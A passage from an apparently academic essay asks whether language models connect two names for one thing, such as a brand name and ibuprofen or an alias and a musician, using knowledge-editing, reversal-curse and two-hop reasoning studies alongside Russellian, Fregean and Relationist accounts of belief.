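| MEMIT | 55 | 22 | 0 | 98 | 79 | 3 |
| IKE | 96 | 1 | 0 | 93 | 5 | 0 |
| SAKE | 45 | 70 | 35 | 47 | 63 | 24 |
| MEGA | 80 | 64 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 25 |

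ROME and MEMIT provide the best evidence about the models themselves. In LLaMA2-7B, their edits usually carried over to other names, as we would expect if the names produced similar activations at the edited layers. The results for SAKE and MEGA are harder to interpret because the detector, rather than the model, may have connected the two names.

IKE's low scores are surprising because the assistant in the Norvadine case also gets its information about ibuprofen from the prompt. But the scores may be due more to the examples in the prompt than to the names. When Chen and colleagues tested IKE on a range of questions related to the edited fact, including some that used other names, it was among the best methods, with 90% correct in Llama 3.1 8B.

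The results also depend heavily on the experiment. *SUIT* (2025) reports that AlphaEdit and its own method scored 100% on RippleEdits questions that use other names for the edited subject, while MEMIT scored 13%. MEMIT also kept only 7% of the related knowledge that it should have left alone, so it may have damaged the model too much for its score on names to be meaningful. RippleEdits counts follow-up questions only for edits that pass an initial check. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) therefore warns against comparing scores directly, since between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits passed in its own experiments.

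An edit can likewise fail to carry over to related questions because of the editing method. GRACE, one of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested, applies an edit only if the activations are close enough to those for the edited question. With GRACE, Llama 3.1 8B answered the edited questions almost perfectly but did no better on related questions than before the edit. This shows how narrowly GRACE applies its edits, and the model might still have connected the names.

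A successful edit also does not have to change the stored fact. Cao and colleagues compared edited models with the originals and found that attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, while attention and the MLPs together suppressed the old one. So if an edit also changes the answer for "Jack Back", the two names may share only the route by which the edit overrides the original answer.

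The scores for descriptions are very low. With every method that changed the weights, the model was much more likely to give the new answer when the question used another name for the thing than when it described it. AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% for other names and 0% for descriptions. This is probably because a name gives the model its subject in the early layers, while with a description the model first has to work out who or what fits it. By then the computation may have passed the layers that contain the edit.

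### Identities that work in only one direction

A model might also connect two names by learning a statement that they refer to the same thing. But models often can't use such a statement in both directions, a failure that Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. They found that a model trained on sentences like "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" could fail to name her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time".

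The reversal curse also affects sentences without "is", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, and swapping the two ends of a sentence doesn't always preserve its meaning. Swapping the names in an identity statement does, so if Jack Back is David Guetta, then David Guetta is Jack Back. A model with the reversal curse might still learn to get from "Jack Back" to "David Guetta" but not the other way round. It could then use what it knows about Guetta to answer questions about Jack Back, but it couldn't use what it had learned only under "Jack Back" to answer questions about Guetta.

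*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had overcome the reversal curse. The models saw some facts in only one direction and most others in both, and were then tested on the missing direction. Accuracy was close to zero with ordinary next-token training, but much higher when the models were trained to fill in hidden words. On invented celebrities, BERT-Large reached 86% and Gemma-3 4B reached 45%. Both fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for.

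They then compared activations to find out whether the successful models had one record of each fact or two. In both models, the activations for a fact were far from those for its reverse. A simple classifier could not tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts, which in Gemma's case included completely unrelated ones. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored each direction separately.

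We would expect some distance between the two directions, because the researchers measured activations just before the answer, when the model was about to produce different words. But if the model had one record for both directions, a fact should still be closer to its reverse than to an unrelated fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so it could have missed a nonlinear connection between the two directions. The experiment still shows that a model can answer correctly in both directions without a shared record that we can find.

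Wang and Sun have a more general explanation of the reversal curse. They first trained small models on invented facts in which each thing had its own vector instead of a name. These models learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, depending on the model's size and the amount of data. A score of 1 would mean that the right answer always ranked first. So the architecture can learn reversal when it doesn't have to recognise things by their names.

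With names, the early layers have to form a representation of the thing a sentence is about, and the late layers have to form one of the thing the model is about to mention. Wang and Sun conjecture that models fail to connect these two representations. If they are right, a model can have something like a Frege case with only one name. Its representations of Guetta as the subject of a question and as an answer could be as disconnected as Peter's two ways of thinking of Paderewski.

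Their second conjecture is that models have trouble keeping things with similar names separate. Suppose a layer represents two things by the vectors a and b, which it computes from patterns of activation α and β. Training reduces an error L in steps of size η. If we ignore changes in the earlier layers, one step changes a by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the change that would improve a. The second comes from b and grows with the overlap between α and β, so what the model learns about one person also affects its representation of another with a similar name.

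The same overlap that causes confusion between two people would help with two names for one person, although Wang and Sun don't discuss that case. A model that learned something about "J M Coetzee" would automatically change its representation of "J. M. Coetzee" too. The overlap would help little with "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" unless earlier layers had already made their representations similar. This could explain why Nishida and colleagues found models more consistent with spelling variants than with aliases.

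### Three tests for coordination in a model

Almotahari and Gray use coordination, the built-in sameness of reference between two representations, to describe people, and the studies of what happens inside models don't use the idea. The following three tests are an extension of the idea to models, which neither they nor the interpretability researchers have proposed:

1. Shared representation: at some layer, the two names produce activations that are closer to each other than to those for similar things, and later layers use what they have in common.
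2. Transfer of interventions: when we change an answer under one name, the answer under the other changes to match, while answers about other things stay the same.
3. Unstated use: when the model gets new information under one name, it acts on it under the other, although neither the prompt nor its own output states that the names belong to one thing.

The information in the third test has to be new because a model might otherwise have learned it under both names. Any of the tests can mislead:

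| Test | Why a model might pass without coordination | Why it might fail despite coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | The names occur in similar sentences or have similar spellings | The names come together in a way that the measurement misses |
| Transfer of interventions | The edit is so broad that it affects other things too | The edit applies too narrowly or damages the model |
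| Unstated use | The model makes a separate identity judgement internally | The model lacks some other knowledge that the task requires |

The tests can also disagree when each is working correctly. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for different names of the same thing are close together in layer 8 and much further apart in the last layer. Two names could therefore pass the first test on their early activations, yet a fact that the model retrieves later might depend on which name the question used. The model would then fail the third test even though it had the information needed to connect the names.

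It could also pass the second test and fail the third. If we edited the weights so that the assistant treated ibuprofen as dangerous, it might start warning people about Norvadine. But the original instruction to keep the patient off ibuprofen is in the prompt, and the assistant might still not apply it to Norvadine.

The most important disagreement arises when a model passes the second and third tests because "Norvadine" first calls up "ibuprofen". The model would then behave just like one with coordinated representations, but it would rely on an internal step from one name to the other, as the detective relies on her judgement that the butler is the burglar. Coordination is supposed to make that step unnecessary. The first test can help, since the activations for the two names should stay distinct until the model calls up "ibuprofen". Researchers could then suppress the activations for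 "ibuprofen" after the model reads "Norvadine". If the warning disappeared, that would suggest the model needed the step, though they would have to check that they hadn't also removed its knowledge of what the drug does.

The third test matters most for explaining what a model does, because it shows whether the model uses information given under one name when it responds to the other. In the Norvadine case, we could tell the assistant that the patient has reacted badly to ibuprofen, and then have her say that she is about to take Norvadine. We would also need a second conversation in which she mentions a brand of some unrelated drug that is safe for her, because an assistant that warned her about both might just be cautious about unfamiliar names.

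## Whether explanation by reference alone holds for language models

Almotahari and Gray write about people, so applying their account to the Norvadine assistant extends it. The generalisations (W) and (W+) below and the arguments about what is normal for a model are not theirs.

Some published work on models starts from Frege instead. Ohmer and colleagues treat translations and paraphrases as possible changes of sense. *A Type Theory of Sense* (2026), a formal theory of meaning, represents "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" as two states that present the same object, and gives a language model's internal states as an example. A Russellian would say that the two states have the same content and differ only in how they are implemented.

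### The three variants under each view

The assistant has an instruction to keep a patient off ibuprofen. A Russellian can explain its warnings with a generalisation modelled on (R):

> (W) If an assistant aims to keep person p from taking drug d, and represents p as about to take d, then, other things being equal, it will warn p.

In variant A, the patient says she is about to take ibuprofen, and (W) explains the warning. To check that the assistant isn't just reacting to the word "ibuprofen", we can change its aim. If we instructed it to make sure she takes her ibuprofen, the same message should lead it to encourage her. (W) would then be one of several patterns in which the same belief leads to different but sensible responses, which is what Almotahari and Gray expect of rationalising generalisations.

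In variant B, she says she is about to take Norvadine. Since Norvadine is ibuprofen, the assistant meets both conditions in (W), but it doesn't warn her. The principle of Exceptionalism covers this case because (W) requires the aim and the belief to be about the same drug, and the assistant's two representations of that drug are not coordinated. So variant B is an exception to (W), not a counterexample, provided that coordination is normal for the assistant.

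(W) also requires the same person in both places. The instruction refers to "the patient" and the message uses "I", but the assistant connects these without difficulty, so the problem is only with the drug. The assistant is an exception only to (W). If it tells the patient to take Norvadine with food, we can explain that in the ordinary way, by its aim of helping her and its beliefs about the drug.

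One could object that "Norvadine" names a product containing ibuprofen, not the drug itself. The assistant would then lack an ordinary belief about what the product contains. Referential content can describe that belief, so variant B would not be a Frege case. This is a reasonable way to understand many brand names, and it makes them less troublesome for Russellians than pseudonyms like "Jack Back". To keep the example, we can suppose that people use "Norvadine" for the drug itself, as many English speakers use "aspirin", which began as a brand name.

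In variant C, the patient mentions Norvadine and gets no warning, then mentions ibuprofen and gets one. Suppose she is talking about the same tablet both times, so that the second message adds nothing in terms of reference. (W) explains why the assistant warned her, but not why it waited. For that, a Russellian needs a mixed-level generalisation like (R+):

> (W+) If an assistant aims to keep p off d and represents p as about to take d, but its representations of d are not coordinated, then other things being equal it will not warn p. If it later gains a representation of p as about to take d that is coordinated with its aim, then other things being equal it will warn p.

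Fregeans and Relationists would each add a condition to (W) itself. Fregeans would require the aim and the belief to present the drug through the same sense. Relationists would require the two states' representations of the drug to be semantically coordinated.

| | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russellian | (W) applies in the normal way | (W) applies, but the assistant is an exception | (W) explains the warning and (W+) its timing |
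| Fregean | The aim and the belief share a sense | The senses differ, so the generalisation does not apply | The second message produces a belief with the right sense |
| Relationist | The aim and the belief are coordinated in content | They are not coordinated, so the generalisation does not apply | The second message produces a coordinated belief |

### Frequent failures and normal functioning

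For Almotahari and Gray, what is normal depends on proper functioning and not on frequency. Variant B could therefore be an exception even if models often give different answers under different names, and a flip rate of 24%, or even 60%, would not by itself refute (W).

Flip rates are still relevant, because if a model almost never connected two names for one thing, it would be hard to argue that any process in the model works to connect them. Pythia-12B did much better than that, although it may have gotten some answers right by chance or learned some facts separately under each name.

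We also need to know what proper functioning is for a model. The developers' wishes don't settle this, because a developer can want a product to do something that nothing in its design brings about, and we would then call the design inadequate, not the result abnormal. The developers of a medical assistant presumably want it to warn users about ibuprofen whatever the users call it, so it malfunctions by their standard in variant B, but that isn't enough to defend (W). Almotahari and Gray's defence relies on inquiry, so to defend (W) in the same way, a Russellian has to find a similar process in models.

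### What could play the part of inquiry

Frederica goes next door because she cares how Stefani is, and she adds what she learns there to what she already knows about Stefani. A model gets information from its training text, from the conversation and sometimes from searches, and some of these resemble her visit more closely than others.

Training resembles it least, because the model doesn't choose its training text or look for facts about anyone. Whether it learns something under "David Guetta" or "Jack Back" depends on which name the writer happened to use, much as Fred's new belief depended on his friend's coin.

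However, what a model has already learned affects what it learns next. A sentence about "David Guetta" produces activations similar to those that earlier sentences about him produced, so training is likely to adjust some of the same weights. Almotahari and Gray write that "coordination begets coordination", but in training this may happen mainly among sentences that use the same name.

In variant B, though, the assistant's aim comes from the instruction and its belief from the patient's message. Training contributes only what the assistant knows about the two names. The assistant did nothing to find out what the patient was taking, and it would have warned her if she had said "ibuprofen". So within this conversation, it is very similar to the creature whose beliefs depend on a coin.

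Its situation may even be worse, because the choice of name isn't random. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health interventions that models recommend, counted how often their responses used brand and generic names for three drugs. When responses mentioned sertraline under either name, 16.5% of those to clinicians used the brand name, Zoloft, compared with 35.3% of those to patients. For aripiprazole, or Abilify, the figures were 13.4% and 36.7%. These figures describe the models' choices, but if clinicians and patients themselves differ in the same way, an instruction from a clinician and a message from a patient will regularly use different names for the same drug.

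The same counts also give some support to the Russellian view. Of 1,419 responses that used "Zoloft", 1,370 also used "sertraline", and 420 of the 428 that used "Abilify" also used its generic name. For "Vyvanse", only 967 of 1,310 responses also used "lisdexamfetamine". A model that writes both names, especially with one in brackets after the other, has the connection between them available for the rest of the conversation.

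Looking something up is much more like Frederica's visit. Suppose the assistant searches the patient's medical record for "ibuprofen" because it aims to keep her off ibuprofen. If it finds an entry under that name, the belief it gains will normally be coordinated with the aim that prompted the search. If the record lists only "Norvadine", a simple search finds nothing. The assistant will still fail to warn her, but it has gained no belief that she takes the drug, so this is not an exception to (W). Searching by name therefore tends to produce coordinated beliefs or none, and the argument about inquiry depends on this.

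A search can also connect names that the model doesn't connect itself. *From Location Phrases to Geographic Entities* (2026) describes a system for finding people by location that failed to match the query "SLC" to Salt Lake City. Adding "SLC" to the city's entry and recomputing that entry's vector fixed the problem without changing the model's weights. Adding aliases doesn't always help, since an earlier version of the system got worse when it included less reliable abbreviations. But the example shows that an agent's success under different names can depend on a database outside the model.

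This suggests a more demanding test. Suppose the assistant searches for "ibuprofen", and the search tool, which has a list of brand names, returns "Norvadine, twice daily" without explanation. A careful person would ask why the search returned that entry. If the assistant ignored it, its inquiry into ibuprofen would leave it with an uncoordinated belief about ibuprofen. If agents usually did this, the premise that inquiry normally produces coordinated attitudes would be false for them.

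A model that writes out its reasoning can also inquire without a search tool. Because its aim concerns a drug, it may check what Norvadine is, recall that it is ibuprofen and then warn the patient. It would rely on a separate judgement of identity, as the detective did with the butler. To cover such models, a Russellian should therefore say that the normal way to satisfy (W) is either by coordination or by an identity that the model recalls or looks up in pursuing its aim.

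### Whether training favours coordination

A Russellian could also argue that training tends to connect names, even though it isn't inquiry. People who write about Jack Back often know that he is David Guetta, and may mention songs he released under his own name. A model that connects the names can predict such text better. This argument fits Nishida and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on how often a text mentions someone under any name.

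But training may not lead a model to connect two names when separate associations predict the text equally well. If articles about Jack Back never mention anything that a reader would need to know about Guetta, connecting the names does little to improve the model's predictions. Sometimes the model predicts better by keeping names separate. For example, to predict what Lois Lane will say about Clark Kent, it must not assume she knows everything it has learned about Superman. So next-token training probably favours a more complicated ability than coordination, that of connecting two names or keeping them separate depending on who is speaking.

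*LMEnt* (2025) compares passages that name people and things explicitly ("Donald Trump") with passages that use an alias ("the 47th president") or a pronoun. Among facts that occur often in the training text, those a model answered correctly had a slightly higher proportion of explicit mentions, and the difference was larger for the most frequent facts. If training fully coordinated names, aliases and pronouns, we might expect the form of a mention to make no difference. But the result is a correlation, and pronouns can be hard to interpret for reasons unrelated to Frege cases.

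Training on tasks could favour coordination more directly, because it rewards finishing a task and not just predicting the next word. If the instructions for a practice task use "ibuprofen" and the records use "Norvadine", an agent will often fail unless it connects the names. If each practice task uses one name throughout, the training doesn't reward connecting names. This is a conjecture about what the training would reward.

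Researchers could test whether training favours coordination when coordination is useful by training two models on the same invented facts about things with two names each. One model's tasks would often require it to combine what it had learned under both names, while the other's would not. If only the first model came to use new information given under one name when acting on the other, without being told in that task to connect them, this would be good evidence that training has this effect. The experiment would also need pairs of different things with similar names, because a model could otherwise succeed by treating everything similar as the same.

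Another test would suppress whatever connects two names in an ordinary trained model. If this made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, the connection would be doing something that training rewards. If it made no difference, the Russellian would have little reason to say that connecting the names was part of the model's proper functioning.

### Identities that a model states but does not use

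Suppose the assistant correctly answers "ibuprofen" when we ask what Norvadine is, but still gives no warning in variant B. The larger models that Gallifant and colleagues tested behaved similarly with real drug names.

The assistant already has the information, whereas Frederica does not. She could think about "Stefani" and "Lady Gaga" all day without discovering that they are the same woman, and if someone told her, she would go next door. A closer human example is a tired nurse who could pass a test on drug names but gives acetaminophen to a patient who has just had Tylenol. When someone points this out, she realises that she already knew Tylenol is acetaminophen and should have thought of it.

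In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught invented facts to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, and then asked questions that required combining two of them. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the intermediate steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. A model that had learned in the same way that Norvadine is ibuprofen might be able to state this fact but use it only after writing it down. The models are from 2024, and facts that appear many times in ordinary training may be easier to combine.

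A model's activations also provide evidence that it can use information for one purpose but not another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of several characters, one after another. While the model was reading about one character, its activations still contained information about the previous one. The model used this information to tell who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had conflicting traits, but not to answer a question such as "What is the tall entity's name?", even though a simple probe could read the answer from the activations.

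These experiments concern different characters, not two names for the same character, so they show only that this kind of gap is possible. The gap may also disappear in later models. Bogdan and Lindsey found that several models had trouble with sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", in which one word has to be connected with two people's actions, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them.

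An identity that the model states but doesn't use is hard to describe by reference alone. If we add to (W) the condition that the assistant believes Norvadine to be ibuprofen, then in terms of reference we have added only the belief that a certain drug is itself. A Russellian has to say instead that the assistant has a state with this content, but that the state has no effect when the assistant decides whether to warn the patient. That is a fact about implementation, so the explanation is again mixed-level.

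Almotahari and Gray's argument doesn't directly cover such a case, because they set aside explicit judgements of identity, and the assistant has such a judgement or can produce one when asked.

Even so, the assistant's failure may be easier to call abnormal than Frederica's. Unlike her, the assistant had everything it needed to see what it should do and failed to use it, which looks more like a defect.

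But a failure is a defect only if the model normally succeeds at that kind of task. When the four models in the two-hop experiments had to answer immediately, they never seemed able to combine the facts they had learned. If nothing in the models could produce a success, it would be strange to call each failure a defect. When they wrote out their reasoning, they usually combined the facts, so a failure then would be a defect. The same missed warning could therefore be an exception to (W) in an assistant that reasons in writing and evidence against (W) in one that answers immediately.

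One can also doubt whether the assistant believes that Norvadine is ibuprofen. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while what someone accepts can depend on what is at stake. They also mention the view that beliefs are fragmented, so that different situations bring out different ones. They argue that present methods of probing a model's activations are too coarse to tell these possibilities apart, and that we need to observe the model's behaviour in many contexts.

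We could test whether the assistant treats Norvadine as ibuprofen in a quiz, in a question about price and in a question about an allergy. If it did so only in the quiz, it would be misleading to say simply that it believes Norvadine is ibuprofen. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, draws a comparison with human beliefs that are poorly connected to the rest of what someone thinks. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but often fail to fit this into their general picture of the world. Shevlin suggests treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how freely a belief combines with others. By that standard, the assistant's state would be belief-like when we ask directly what Norvadine is, and much less so when the assistant needs that information to warn someone about an allergy.

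### What we can predict about a new name

Suppose another brand of ibuprofen goes on sale, and the patient says she is about to take it. The reply a Russellian, a Relationist or a sceptic gives about Norvadine also affects what we should expect the assistant to do in this case.

From (W), a Russellian can predict that the assistant will warn her, other things being equal. This is useful if the assistant normally looks up unfamiliar drugs, because we can expect a warning without knowing how its weights represent the new name. We can also expect related behaviour, such as suggesting a different painkiller. But if the assistant has never seen the name and answers without looking it up, (W) wrongly leads us to expect a warning, and calling the missing warning an exception afterwards doesn't help us predict it.

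The Relationist's generalisation predicts a warning only if the assistant coordinates the new name with "ibuprofen". We can't tell from it whether the assistant will do this, so it is no more informative about the new name than (W), but it includes the condition we need to check. We can't safely assume coordination in an assistant that receives information passively and answers at once, and a generalisation without it omits a condition that often decides the outcome. The Relationist has a better case with such an assistant than with people.

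A Relationist can also point to an odd consequence of the Russellian defence. If (W) holds for an assistant with a search tool and fails for the same model without one, Explanationism seems to imply that adding the tool changes what belongs to the content of the assistant's attitudes. A Russellian can accept this, because she takes content to be whatever the right generalisations require, and the tool changes which generalisations hold. But it is simpler to say that the assistant has the same kind of content with or without the tool, and that the tool helps it connect names. A Relationist can say this because she includes coordination in both cases, whereas a Russellian must first find a normal process of connection in the model without the tool.

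Someone who thinks mixed-level explanations come first for language models can make more detailed predictions. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) compares single-token names with names the tokenizer splits into a few pieces, and measures how accessible certain information is from each. The average difference in one set of names strongly predicted the difference in names outside that set. This fact about implementation lets us predict something about a name we haven't tested.

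The spelling of a drug's name can also help. When Mo and colleagues added real drug endings to everyday words, making names like "tablecillin", models tended to treat them as real medicines. So an assistant might warn the patient about an unfamiliar name ending in "-profen" because it recognises the ending, without connecting the name to ibuprofen. But when Mo and colleagues tested endings on ten invented stems in two small models, few worked reliably with all ten, and a brand name usually has no such ending.

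These predictions are a good reason to use mixed-level explanations routinely with models, but they don't show that such explanations can replace (W). The tokens of a new name can help us predict whether the assistant will connect it with ibuprofen, but we still need to know the assistant's aim to predict that it will then give a warning. If the instruction were to remind the patient to take ibuprofen, the same connection would lead to a reminder. Almotahari and Gray's claim that mixed-level explanations depend on rationalising ones therefore seems right here, even if we need both much more often than we do with people.

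A sceptic can reply that if a model's responses depend so much on names, there is no point in talking about its attitudes. Shevlin thinks lower-level facts can sometimes undermine the case for attributing a particular mental state, though less so for belief than for pain or emotion. He also thinks attributions to models are appropriate when they track "stable, context-robust patterns of behaviour". If every change of name produced an unpredictable response, (W) would describe no such pattern, and we would do better to predict each response from the statistics of the training text.

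The sceptic may well be right about a small model that answers isolated questions. But failing to connect two names isn't enough to show that an assistant has no attitudes, since Lois Lane has beliefs about Superman and Clark Kent without knowing they are the same man. What the assistant does after someone makes the connection for it matters more. If we tell it that the new brand is ibuprofen, and it then warns the patient, withdraws its advice about when to take the tablets and suggests something else, we can explain all three responses by one aim and one belief. If it repeats that the brand is ibuprofen but still recommends a dose, the sceptic has a much better case.
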